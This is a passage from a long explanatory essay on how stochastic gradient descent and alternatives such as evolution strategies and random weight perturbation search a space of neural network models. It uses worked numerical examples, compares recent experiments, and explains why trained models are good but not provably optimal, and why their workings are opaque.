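# Stochastic gradient descent as a search over models: why training finds good but not optimal solutions, and why their workings are opaque

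## How training searches a space of candidate models

Engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant to train almost all neural networks, the programs behind present-day image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. A neural network is a long arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and training means finding values for these numbers that make the formula do some task well. SGD starts from random values and repeatedly changes all of them slightly, each time in the direction that lowers the formula's error on a few examples. Nobody writes instructions for the task itself. The result is usually a good model, though there is no general guarantee that it is the best one, and the people who trained it usually cannot say how it works.

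### Writing a program and searching for one

In ordinary programming, a programmer who wants a computer to play tic-tac-toe writes down what to do in each situation (as second player, take the middle if it is free, and so on), so the programmer has to know how to play. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, a 2021 explainer on how deep learning works, describes another approach, in which the programmer specifies only a template. The template requires the program to take in the moves made so far and output a legal next move. A great many programs fit it, and some of them play very well. A computer can search for one of those by trying out candidates, so the programmer doesn't need to play well.

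Cotra divides such a set-up into four parts. The model space (she writes "search space" or "model class") is the set of all programs that fit the template, and each of these programs is a candidate model. The training data are examples of the task, such as labelled photographs for image recognition or, for a game, the games that the candidates play. The performance metric turns a candidate's results into a number, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The optimisation algorithm is the rule for moving through the model space to a candidate that scores well.

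For tic-tac-toe, the crudest optimisation algorithm is exhaustive search, which plays every candidate against every other and keeps the one that wins most. The model space is finite, because no position offers more than nine moves and no game lasts more than nine moves, but it is very large. A program that moves second needs a reply to each of nine openings, with eight free squares each time, so there are 8⁹, or about 134 million, ways to choose its first replies. Including its second replies brings the count above 10⁵⁷.

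Local search tests only some of the possible strategies. It starts with a random strategy, has it play against a copy of itself, changes a few of its moves at random until a changed version beats the old one, and repeats the process from the winner. This takes far fewer games than testing every strategy, and it ends with a strategy that seems strong but may not be the strongest. SGD is a local search in this sense, except that it calculates its changes instead of making them at random.

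Cotra deliberately writes "search", "find" and "select" where most introductions write "learn" and "teach", because she thinks machine learning resembles natural selection more than human learning. She acknowledges that whether this is true of the techniques that might produce very powerful systems is largely an empirical question. The word "search" can be misleading, because SGD has only one candidate at a time and makes a small correction to it to get the next, rather than comparing two candidates and picking the better one.

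### Parameters and loss

Most machine learning searches over numbers rather than the lists of moves that make up tic-tac-toe strategies. For example, the template y = a·x + b turns an input x (such as the temperature) into a prediction of y (such as ice cream sales). Its parameters are a and b. Setting a = 24.578 and b = 3.87 gives one candidate model. Every other pair of numbers gives another, so this model space is an infinite plane, and exhaustive search is impossible.

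A neural network is a template of the same kind with more blanks. Cotra's small example turns three numbers into two. It computes two weighted sums of the inputs, using six parameters, called weights, and replaces any negative sum with zero. It then repeats the process on those two results, using four more weights. For example, with inputs (2, 1, 4) and weights (1, −1, 0.5), a sum is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, which stays the same. With weights (−1, −1, 0.5), it is −1, which becomes 0. With ten weights in total, the model space has ten dimensions. The largest networks in regular use when Cotra wrote had hundreds of billions of weights.

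The architecture, meaning the layout of sums and layers, stays fixed during training. Only the parameters change, and each complete setting of them, usually written θ (theta), is one point in the model space. Almost any task fits this form once its inputs and outputs are lists of numbers. For example, a tic-tac-toe board becomes nine numbers, with 1 for X, −1 for O and 0 for a blank. A well-known theorem shows that a large enough network can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another, given the right parameters, but training still has to find those parameters.

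Practitioners mostly use a loss as the score, a number that is lower for better models. *Mathematics of Data Science*, a graduate textbook by Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), lists several. The usual one for predicting quantities is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, averaged over the examples. For classification, the number of wrong answers is a poor guide for a search by small changes, because a tiny change in the weights normally leaves every answer the same. Cross-entropy loss avoids this problem by using the probability that the model assigns to the right label and taking minus its natural logarithm. If the probability that the model gives "beagle" for a photograph of a beagle rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the loss on that photograph falls from 0.69 to 0.11, even though the model's answer is "beagle" both times.

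The loss also depends on the data. The training loss is the average over the examples used in the search. The test loss is the same average over examples the search never used, and is the better guide to how the model will do on new cases. Bandeira and colleagues mention a common split of 70 per cent of the data for training, 20 per cent for testing and 10 per cent for validation, which is used to settle choices such as the size of the network. They want the test data kept aside until the end, because a model tuned against it will look better than it is.

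### One step of the search

Suppose someone raises one parameter by a tiny amount and leaves the rest alone. The rate at which the loss changes in response is the partial derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each parameter. Taken as a direction in the model space, it is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so SGD goes the opposite way:

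θ ← θ − η·g

In the update rule, the θ on the right is the current setting of all the parameters, and the θ on the left is the setting that replaces it. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that the engineer chooses to scale the length of the step. The gradient of the loss at the current θ, averaged over a randomly drawn set of training examples called a batch, is g. For a neural network, software computes g by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the output. Training repeats this update with one batch after another, often millions of times.

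The template y = a·x + b is small enough to do by hand. Let the batch consist of two examples, (1, 3) and (2, 5), each an input followed by its true output, and start at a = 0, b = 0. The model predicts 0 both times. Prediction minus truth is −3 for one example and −5 for the other, so the mean squared error is (9 + 25)/2 = 17. The derivative with respect to a is the sum of the errors, each multiplied by its input: (−3)·1 + (−5)·2 = −13. The derivative with respect to b is the plain sum of the errors, −8. (The general formula has a factor of 2/n in front, where n is the size of the batch. With two examples it equals 1.) Both derivatives are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and a has the stronger effect. With a learning rate of 0.1 the update gives

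a ← 0 − 0.1·(−13) = 1.3
b ← 0 − 0.1·(−8) = 0.8

The new model, y = 1.3x + 0.8, predicts 2.1 and 3.4. It misses by 0.9 and 1.6, so the loss is (0.81 + 2.56)/2 = 1.685, about a tenth of what it was before the step. Another step on the same batch gives a = 1.71, b = 1.05 and a loss of about 0.169.

The line y = 2x + 1 runs through both points exactly. As Cotra notes, linear regression does not need a search, since a formula gives the best a and b directly. No such formula exists for neural networks in general. The line is useful here only because its answer is easy to see. The example also shows why the test loss needs separate attention. The model y = 1.3x + 0.8 has a training loss of 1.685, but for the unseen example (4, 9), which also lies on y = 2x + 1, it predicts 6, a squared error of 9.

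Nothing has been random so far, because the batch contained all the data. If the batch instead contains one randomly drawn example, such as (1, 3), the error is −3, the factor 2/n is 2, and both derivatives are −6.

| Batch | Gradient (for a, for b) | New model (a, b) | Loss on both examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (2, 5) | (−13, −8) | (1.3, 0.8) | 1.685 |
| (1, 3) only | (−6, −6) | (0.6, 0.6) | 6.74 |
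| (2, 5) only | (−20, −10) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The method is called "stochastic" because a randomly drawn example determines where the search goes next. Drawing (2, 5) reaches the exact answer in a single step, but only because of the numbers in this example. More importantly, the two single-example gradients average to (−13, −8), the gradient on all the data. Each is therefore an unbiased estimate of that gradient, meaning it can be far off in any one draw but is right on average.

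A step on a single example can even make the model worse. At a = 3, b = −0.4, the prediction is 0.4 too low on (1, 3) and 0.6 too high on (2, 5), and the loss is 0.26. A step on (1, 3) alone, again with learning rate 0.1, moves the parameters to 3.08 and −0.32 and raises the loss on the pair to 0.38. With a smaller learning rate the loss would rise less, but it would still rise, because at this point a step on (1, 3) increases the error on (2, 5) by more than it reduces the error on (1, 3). Bandeira and colleagues therefore agree with Higham and Higham that "descent" is a bit of a misnomer.

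Engineers accept the noise because small batches require less computation. On a training set of a million examples, computing the gradient on a batch of a hundred takes a ten-thousandth of the work of computing the full gradient, so the search can take ten thousand rough steps with the same computation as one exact step.

A step can raise the loss if the learning rate is too large. If the first step on both examples had used a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would have gone far past the target, to a = 6.5, b = 4, and raised the loss from 17 to about 100. Bandeira and colleagues prove that a step along the full gradient never raises the loss if the learning rate η is at most 1/L, where L is a bound on how fast the gradient changes from one place to another. For the two examples above, L is about 6.85, so the limit is about 0.146. Rates below this limit may make the search slow. Noise from the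 batches does not go away by itself, so engineers often shrink the learning rate as training proceeds.

The mathematics goes back to Robbins and Monro's *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951), which gives a procedure for finding the level x at which the average response of an experiment reaches a given value. The average response is assumed to rise with x, but each individual response is noisy. The procedure corrects x after each response, and the corrections shrink roughly like 1/n, where n is the number of steps so far. SGD applies the same idea, where the noisy response is the gradient on a random batch and the value to reach is zero.

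### Momentum and Adam

Few people train large networks with the bare update. Momentum adds a velocity v, which carries over part of the previous step:

v ← μ·v − η·g
θ ← θ + v

The coefficient μ (mu) usually lies between 0.9 and 0.99. Steps add up when they keep pointing the same way and largely cancel when they alternate. This helps where the loss forms a long valley with steep walls and an almost flat floor, in which the plain update zigzags between the walls and makes little progress. It does not always help. On the two examples above, starting from rest with μ = 0.9, the second step overshoots to a = 2.88, b = 1.77 and a loss of 4.56, where the plain update had reached 0.169.

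Adam, short for adaptive moment estimation, also averages past gradients, but it divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. On the first step, this division cancels the gradient's size and leaves only its sign. From a = b = 0 with learning rate 0.1, Adam moves to a = 0.1, b = 0.1, although one derivative is −13 and the other −8. Parameters with small gradients move about as far as parameters with large ones. According to Bandeira and colleagues, Adam is often chosen for speed, but for some architectures switching to SGD with momentum in the final stages has given better results on test data. Momentum and Adam change the length and direction of each step, but training still considers one candidate at a time and corrects it using gradients from random batches.

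### Where the search can come to rest

Where the gradient is zero, the plain update changes nothing. A setting of this kind is a stationary point, and it need not be a good model. Take a made-up loss with a single parameter w:

L(w) = 3w⁴ + 4w³ − 12w² + 32

Its derivative is 12·w·(w − 1)·(w + 2), which is zero at w = −2, w = 0 and w = 1. The loss at these settings is 0, 32 and 27, respectively. The setting w = −2 is the global minimum, since no other setting has a lower loss. The setting w = 1 is a local minimum, since every nearby setting has a higher loss, and w = 0 is a local maximum. Descent in small steps from w = 0.5 ends at the local minimum, with a loss of 27, while descent from w = −0.5 ends at the global minimum. The derivative is zero at both minima, so its value there doesn't indicate which has the lower loss.

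Functions of two or more parameters can also have saddle points. The function x² − y² has a zero gradient at the origin, but it rises in the x direction and falls in the y direction, so the origin is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Stationary points can also form whole flat regions. If every weighted sum in Cotra's ten-weight network is negative on every training example, the network replaces all the sums with zeros. They stay zero after a slight change in any weight, so the gradient is zero even though the model may be useless.

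The loss for the straight line is shaped like a bowl, with one stationary point at a = 2, b = 1. The loss of a neural network can have many local minima and saddle points. The gradient also differs from batch to batch, so SGD with a small fixed learning rate generally ends up moving around near a local minimum without settling on it.

For the straight line, we can write the whole loss as a formula, compare any candidate with the best one, and tell what the model does from two numbers. We can do none of this for a network with billions of weights. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) writes that people usually know very little about the inner workings of the model they end up with, just that it seems to be doing a good job. This leaves three questions: how much information about the model space SGD has when it takes a step, how close its final model comes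 to the best one in that space, and what anyone knows about how that model works, given that training checked only its score.

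## In what sense the search is black-box

Training can be called a black-box search in three senses. In the first, the search method receives only a score for each candidate model. SGD is not black-box in this sense, because it also uses gradients. In the second, the method receives scores and gradients but has no other access to the function it is minimising. Whether SGD qualifies depends on whether backpropagation counts as part of the method. In the third, the programmer specifies how to score a solution but not the solution itself, and SGD is clearly black-box in this sense.

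### Scores, oracles and specifications

A zeroth-order method receives only scores, while a first-order method also receives gradients. The local search for tic-tac-toe strategies was zeroth-order because it used only which version won. For the line y = a·x + b with both parameters at zero, a zeroth-order method would receive only the loss, 17. SGD also receives the derivatives −13 and −8, so it is first-order, and "trial and error" is a poor description of it.

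Optimisation theorists use "black-box" more broadly. In the model that Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed in the 1970s, a method submits a point to an "oracle", which returns facts about the function at that point, typically its value and gradient. The method may rely on general assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the gradient changes, but it has no access to the function's formula. The model measures a method's efficiency by the number of calls it makes to the oracle, regardless of how much computation each call takes. First-order methods are black-box in this sense, including SGD, whose oracle returns noisy gradients.

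SGD's update rule, θ ← θ − η·g, fits the black-box picture. Apart from the current weights θ, it uses only the gradient g, and it would work the same way if g came from a simulation of an aircraft wing. But backpropagation, which computes g, needs the model's weights and intermediate results. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, where the input is 2, the true output is 5, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5. The intermediate result is 6, the output is 3, and the squared error is 4. Backpropagation starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, 2·(3 − 5) = −4. It multiplies this by the intermediate result to get the derivative for w₂, −4·6 = −24. It also multiplies −4 by w₂ to get the derivative for the intermediate result, −2, and multiplies that by the input to get the derivative for w₁, −4.

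This calculation needs the 6 and the 0.5, which are both inside the model, so someone who could only send inputs to the model and read its outputs could not do it. So the training program as a whole is not black-box in Nemirovski and Yudin's sense, although the update rule is. The program's access to the model is narrow, though, because backpropagation uses the derivative of each multiplication and addition and doesn't depend on what the 6 stands for. It can therefore run through every operation in a network without making the network any less opaque to the people training it.

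The remaining meaning of "black-box" concerns the programmer rather than the algorithm. SGD fits it completely, and so does exhaustive search, because in both cases the programmer writes only the template and the performance metric. The programmer may know the right answer for every training example, as with labelled photographs, and still have no idea what calculation would produce those answers from the pixels.

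### What the gradient saves

A score-only method can recover a gradient by trying small changes, a technique called finite differences. In the line example, raising a from 0 to 0.001 lowers the loss from 17 to 16.9870, and dividing the change by 0.001 gives −13.0. Doing the same with b gives −8.0. This took three evaluations of the loss, one at the starting point and one for each of the two parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 7 billion evaluations for every step.

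Backpropagation gets all 7 billion derivatives from one forward and one backward pass through the network, because each layer reuses the results of the layer after it, just as the −4 above was used for both weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) uses the standard estimate that, for a model with P parameters and a text of L tokens (words or pieces of words), a forward pass takes about 2PL arithmetic operations and a backward pass about 4PL. Computing the gradient therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, whatever the size of the model. If a step with backpropagation took one second, the same step with finite differences on the same hardware would take about 74 years.

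This comparison rules out measuring every derivative separately, but it doesn't show that gradients are indispensable. A score-only method can instead change all the parameters at once in a random direction and measure how the score changes. One such trial gives very little information about the gradient, so experiments are needed to show whether a manageable number of trials gives enough. Most of the existing experiments come from a setting in which gradients are less informative than usual.

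### Reinforcement learning as a mixed case

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token in a very large collection of text. The loss is cross-entropy, and backpropagation runs through the whole calculation. Developers then usually train the model further. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and a grader returns a reward. For a mathematics problem, the grader may be a short program that returns 1 if the final number is right and 0 otherwise.

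Such a grader has no useful derivative. It may be a program, a set of software tests or a person, and training needs only the number it returns. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, is still differentiable. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to some question, and R(y) for the reward. The expected reward is J = Σ π(y)·R(y), summed over all possible answers. Since the derivative of π(y) equals π(y) times the derivative of log π(y), the gradient is

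∇J = Σ R(y)·∇π(y) = E[ R(y)·∇log π(y) ]

The E stands for the average over answers drawn from the policy. The reward only multiplies ∇log π(y), so it doesn't need to be differentiated. Backpropagation computes ∇log π(y), the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely. Training draws some answers, adjusts the parameters to make the high-reward ones more likely, and repeats. This method, called the policy gradient, uses a black-box grader to train a model whose internals are fully accessible.

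Subtracting a constant from all the rewards leaves the average in the formula unchanged and can make the estimate less noisy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, draws a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25·0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

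If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. A model that answers correctly once in a thousand attempts will produce a correct answer in only about one group in 125. Even then, the grader returns only one number for each answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long. Backpropagation still finds exactly how to make an answer more or less likely, but the scores give as little information about which answers to favor as they do in any score-only search. This is therefore where score-only methods are most likely to compete with gradients.

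### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are score-only methods that date from the 1960s. They make many copies of a model, add different random noise to the parameters of each, score the copies, and move the original towards the noise that scored well. The version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models has the update rule

θ ← θ + (α/N)·Σ Zₙ·εₙ

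Here N is the number of copies in the population, and εₙ is the random noise for copy n, with one number for each parameter. Each copy runs with parameters θ + σ·εₙ, where σ sets the size of the noise. Zₙ is the copy's reward after subtracting the population's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose the line's parameters are both zero, σ = 0.1, and the noise for two copies happens to be (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their losses are 14.965 and 16.505. If the reward is minus the loss, Z is +1 for the better copy and −1 for the other. The update then raises b but leaves a unchanged, because both copies had raised a by the same amount and so gave no information about it. A gradient step would have changed a more than b. A larger population would make such accidents less harmful.

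The derivation for evolution strategies is almost the same as for the policy gradient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient of the average score over all noisy copies as (1/σ)·E[v·f(θ + σv)], where v is random noise and f is the score. Evolution strategies randomise the parameters rather than the answers. Because the noise has a simple known distribution, they don't need to differentiate the model, which a policy gradient requires.

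Most researchers expected this to fail for large models. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters at most. Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30 on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and changed all the parameters. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (one solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50). They compared evolution strategies with GRPO and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient method, and gave every method the same number of graded training examples. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies, 17.9 with PPO and about 21 with GRPO.

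Gan and Isola later ran the same three methods on some of the same models, giving each about the same amount of computation. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of Countdown problems solved, first in the 2025 experiments and then in Gan and Isola's. GRPO used groups of eight.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 14.8 | 0.3 / 13.0 | 14.4 / 14.9 |
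| 1.5 billion | 0.7 / 6.7 | 14.2 / 27.0 | 13.9 / 27.5 | 37.3 / 44.2 |
| 3 billion | 10.0 / 10.0 | 20.1 / 35.3 | 30.9 / 32.6 | 60.5 / 55.6 |

The two sets of experiments disagree sharply on the smallest model. Qiu and colleagues presented the failure of PPO and GRPO on it as evidence that policy gradients cannot begin to improve a weak model, but in the later runs both methods did about as well as evolution strategies. The policy-gradient results evidently depend heavily on the set-up. Both studies found that evolution strategies did better on the two larger models, so I put more weight on that result, although Countdown is only one task.

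It is still odd that 30 copies are enough. If the score changes smoothly, the step computed from N random directions in d dimensions has a cosine of roughly √(N/d) with the true gradient. For 30 copies and 7 billion parameters, that is about 0.00007, so the step is almost at right angles to the gradient. The usual guess, which Qiu and colleagues share, is that adapting a pretrained model depends on only a few directions, so most of the random movement neither helps nor harms. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, cite some independent support for this, a result in which training just 13 parameters brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

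### Pretraining without backpropagation

Sarkar and colleagues also tried evolution strategies on pretraining, which is a harder test than post-training because it doesn't start from a model that already works. Large populations are slow on ordinary hardware because every copy needs its own full set of noise. Their method, EGGROLL, generates the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of about 16.8 million. Each copy's noise is very restricted, but the sum over many copies can still change the matrix in any direction. At large population sizes, EGGROLL trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies.

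The pretraining experiment used a small recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Its weights were 8-bit integers, so gradients in the usual sense do not exist for them. With a population of 1,048,576, the network reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte (base-2 cross-entropy averaged over the text's bytes). A Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with the same number of layers and width reached 3.58 after training with backpropagation and SGD on equally large batches.

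The experiment shows that a score-only method can pretrain a language model, at least a small one, given enough computation. Population size mattered a great deal, and a population of two did far worse on the same data. The experiment does not show that evolution strategies are better than gradients. The two networks have different architectures and different kinds of numbers for weights, so the gap of 0.18 bits cannot be attributed to the training method. The run with the largest population also used around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the one with backpropagation.

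Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the average update of evolution strategies approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows, provided that the noise shrinks fast enough. On average, then, evolution strategies in very large models move in the direction that gradient ascent on the score would. This average is over all possible noise, and a population of 30 is far too small to approximate it. Still, the theorem suggests that the success of evolution strategies shows only that training can do without backpropagation, given enough compute. It leaves open whether a search can do without any estimate of the gradient, because evolution strategies are themselves a way of estimating one.

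### Random guesses around a trained model

RandOpt, the method that Gan and Isola tested, searches without estimating a gradient. It makes 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, each with small random changes to all the parameters, scores each copy on 200 examples of a task, and keeps the best 50. For a new question, it returns the most common answer among the 50. Evolution strategies would instead use all 5,000 scores to update the model, then make new copies from the updated version. RandOpt makes no such update, so every copy can run at the same time.

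On most of the tasks Gan and Isola tried, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation. It raised the Countdown score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 64.8 to 85.0 per cent, compared with 69.0 for PPO, 68.5 for GRPO and 71.0 for evolution strategies. However, RandOpt took a majority vote over 50 answers per question, while the other three methods gave only one answer. With the same kind of vote, they scored about 79 per cent.

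To explain why guessing works, Gan and Isola measured "solution density", the probability that a random change of a fixed typical size raises the model's score by at least a chosen margin. The density rises with model size. On GSM8K, the share of random changes that left a Qwen2.5 model at least as good rose from 0 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters to 64 per cent at 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. These shares overstate real improvements because they include changes that left the score unchanged, but the density also rose with size when the margin was five percentage points. The changes that helped most on one task often hurt on others.

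Some of the improvement is only in the format of the answers. Gan and Isola broke down the results of a model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, where RandOpt reached 86.7 per cent. The gain included 19.0 per cent of the test set that the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected, and another 12.3 per cent that it had got wrong. So about three fifths of the gain came from correcting the format. A large part of GRPO's gain on the same test also came from format, which makes the comparison between the methods fairer, but most of RandOpt's gain still didn't come from better arithmetic.

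The voting takes a lot of computation. Cendra and colleagues point out that scoring 5,000 copies on 200 examples requires a million generated answers, and every later question requires 50 more. Keeping only the best copy avoids generating 50 answers per question, but for a model with 1.5 billion parameters it lowers accuracy from 59.7 to 48.5 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 76.4 to 67.9 per cent on GSM8K. Gan and Isola recovered most of the GSM8K loss by using SGD to train one model on answers from the 50 copies, which raised accuracy to 74.9 per cent.

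Choosing by score can also fail when the scores come from only 200 examples. Cendra and colleagues replaced random guessing with Bayesian optimisation, a score-only method that uses all earlier scores to choose the next candidate. In most of their tests of a single best copy, Bayesian optimisation with 200 candidates matched or beat RandOpt with 1,000. But in one run on GSM8K, the highest-scoring candidates differed only by luck. Their scores on the 200 selection examples rose from about 80 to 88 per cent, while their accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68 per cent. On MATH-500, Bayesian optimisation ended with models slightly worse than the one it started from.

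### Why the guesses succeed

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, argue that random changes succeed because the pretrained model can already do the task and needs only a slight adjustment. They tested this with an adapter that adds a fixed list of numbers to each layer's output, the same for every input. Any difference between the answers to two questions must therefore come from the original model. The adapter raised average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent. LoRA, a standard adaptation method that trains far more parameters, reached 74.5 per cent.

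A push does not have to be exact to work. When Gröger and colleagues tested nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or format, turning the push by up to 34 degrees typically preserved at least 90 per cent of its benefit. They propose that a random change to the weights succeeds when it happens to land in such a region of effective pushes, and that wide regions are easier to hit. They tested this with a smaller version of RandOpt, trying 300 random changes at several noise sizes and looking for changes that still helped on new examples. On GSM8K they found some in 12 of the 18 models. For the nine behaviours, they found none in the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions, but found some in 17 per cent of the quarter with the widest. In the models where the search found anything, the correlation between the width of a region and the density of successful changes was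 0.43. These results support the proposal, but much of the variation remains unexplained, and the search usually failed even where the regions were widest.

A rival explanation is that the random weights contribute much less to RandOpt's gains. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced those gains, then left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the model's final scores for each token. The numbers were the same for every question, and selection and voting worked as before. At an equal budget, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three. In plain voting, the model answers each question repeatedly with some randomness and the most common answer wins. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 92.1 per cent on Countdown this way, against 91.7 with RandOpt.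 Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8 for voting with the same model, so their evidence that RandOpt beats voting looks weak, at least for this task.

Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers, selection and voting are enough to produce the gains, with selection mattering more for weaker models. They do not rule out useful models near the pretrained weights. Voting cannot explain the density measurements, since each is made on a single changed model. I think the two explanations are compatible, because a pretrained model that already has a skill can be made to use it in many ways, including by a random change to its weights.

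### Guessing from scratch

On either explanation, gradient descent had already done the hard part before the guessing began. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size they tried. RandOpt also failed on GPT-2, which is pretrained but has only about 0.1 billion parameters.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a much smaller network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, 1,000 random changes to its weights had almost no effect on its predictions, and none of them came close to continuing a straight line. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, different changes produced different plausible continuations, some of which followed the line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and random changes did not improve it. Varied pretraining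 seems to create useful alternatives near the trained weights, though Gan and Isola leave open whether the same cause operates in language models.

The timing within pretraining fits this. Gröger and colleagues applied their adapter to saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, another open model, from different points in its training. After 9 billion tokens, a push already raised accuracy on text classification from 57 to 86 per cent. For science questions and several other kinds of task, the model had no skill for a push to bring out until it had trained on about 105 billion tokens. Before then, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer.

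Random guessing can work on small problems, and researchers have used it on tiny networks to study generalisation, but it is impractical for large networks. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and each must fall in the right tenth of its range. A random guess then succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The odds are better for real networks, because many different settings of the weights make good models, but nobody has shown that they are good enough for random guessing to work with a billion weights.

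EGGROLL started from scratch, but it also took many steps, each from where the previous one ended, and used the scores to choose the direction. Several score-only methods compete with policy gradients in post-training, so the claim that gradients are indispensable is too strong there. For pretraining, the best evidence against the claim is one small model that needed about 180 times the computation.

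## What "close to optimal" means and how the gap is measured

Comparing evolution strategies, random guessing and SGD shows which method finds a better model, but not how far that model's loss is from the lowest in its model space. Nobody can measure this gap directly for a large network, because nobody knows the best model. Researchers can still put upper and lower limits on it. If no model can have a loss below some floor, the gap is at most the trained model's loss minus that floor. If someone finds a better model in the same space, the gap is at least the difference between the two models' losses. Both limits depend on which loss is used.

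### Optimal for the training data, for new data or for the task

Suppose a shop sells 3 or 5 ice creams on a cold day and 7 or 9 on a warm one, and all four numbers are equally common. A simple model ignores the weather and predicts the same number c every day, so its model space is a line. The training data are four days with sales of 5, 7, 7 and 9. The mean squared error on these days is lowest at their average, c = 7, where it is 2. Over all days, average sales are 6, so c = 6 is the best prediction for new days. Its mean squared error on them is 5, compared with 6 for c = 7. If the shopkeeper stocks the predicted number and never wants to run out, the best model is c = 9.

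SGD lowers the training loss, so a perfect search would return 7. Someone who calls a trained network "close to optimal" could be comparing it with the equivalent of 7, 6 or 9. Most measurements use one of the first two. For example, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) rank training methods mainly by the final model's loss on C4, a collection of web text. They treat this loss as a good proxy for performance on practical tests, which they also track. A model with a low loss may still not do what its designer intended.

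### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2008), divide a model's shortfall on new data into three parts. Write L for the loss on new data and L* for the loss of the best possible predictor of any kind, inside or outside the model space. Let θ_best be the candidate with the lowest loss on new data, θ_train the candidate with the lowest training loss, and θ_end the candidate that the search returns. Then

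L(θ_end) − L* = [L(θ_best) − L*] + [L(θ_train) − L(θ_best)] + [L(θ_end) − L(θ_train)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the model space. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having only a sample of the data. The third is the optimisation error, which comes from an incomplete search.

In the ice cream example, the best possible predictor uses the weather, predicting 4 on cold days and 8 on warm ones. It is always wrong by one, so its loss is 1. Suppose the search starts at c = 10, moves down and stops early at 7.5.

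| Predictor | Loss on new days | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 8, depending on the weather | 1 | |
| Best constant, 6 | 5 | 4 (approximation) |
| Best constant for the training data, 7 | 6 | 1 (estimation) |
| Constant that the search returns, 7.5 | 7.25 | 1.25 (optimisation) |

If the search starts at 0 instead and stops at 6.5, the training loss is 2.25, the same as at 7.5. But the loss on new days is 5.25, which is lower than at the exact solution, 7, so the third bracket is −0.75. Stopping short can lower the loss on new data because the training loss reaches its minimum at a slightly different value than the loss on new data does.

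Bottou and Bousquet mainly argued that, when compute is limited, a search that stops early on a large dataset can do better than an exact search on a small one. Suppose a search needs a hundred passes over its data to fit it exactly, and there is only enough compute for 1,000 gradient calculations, each on a single day's sales. The search could fit a sample of 10 days exactly. The average of 10 random days will usually differ from the true mean, 6, and this error adds 0.5 to the loss in expectation, which is the variance of daily sales, 5, divided by 10. Alternatively, the search could make one pass over 1,000 days. An exact fit to those days would add only 0.005. Even if the single pass leaves an optimisation error ten times as large, 0.05, the total is 0.055, about a ninth of the 0.5 added by the exact search.

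This is why SGD can be a good choice even though it is slow to find an exact minimum. Finding the minimum of the training loss to six decimal places is wasteful if more data would change the second decimal place. Network size is part of the same tradeoff, since a larger network usually has a lower approximation error but uses more of the budget on every step.

### When the floor is zero

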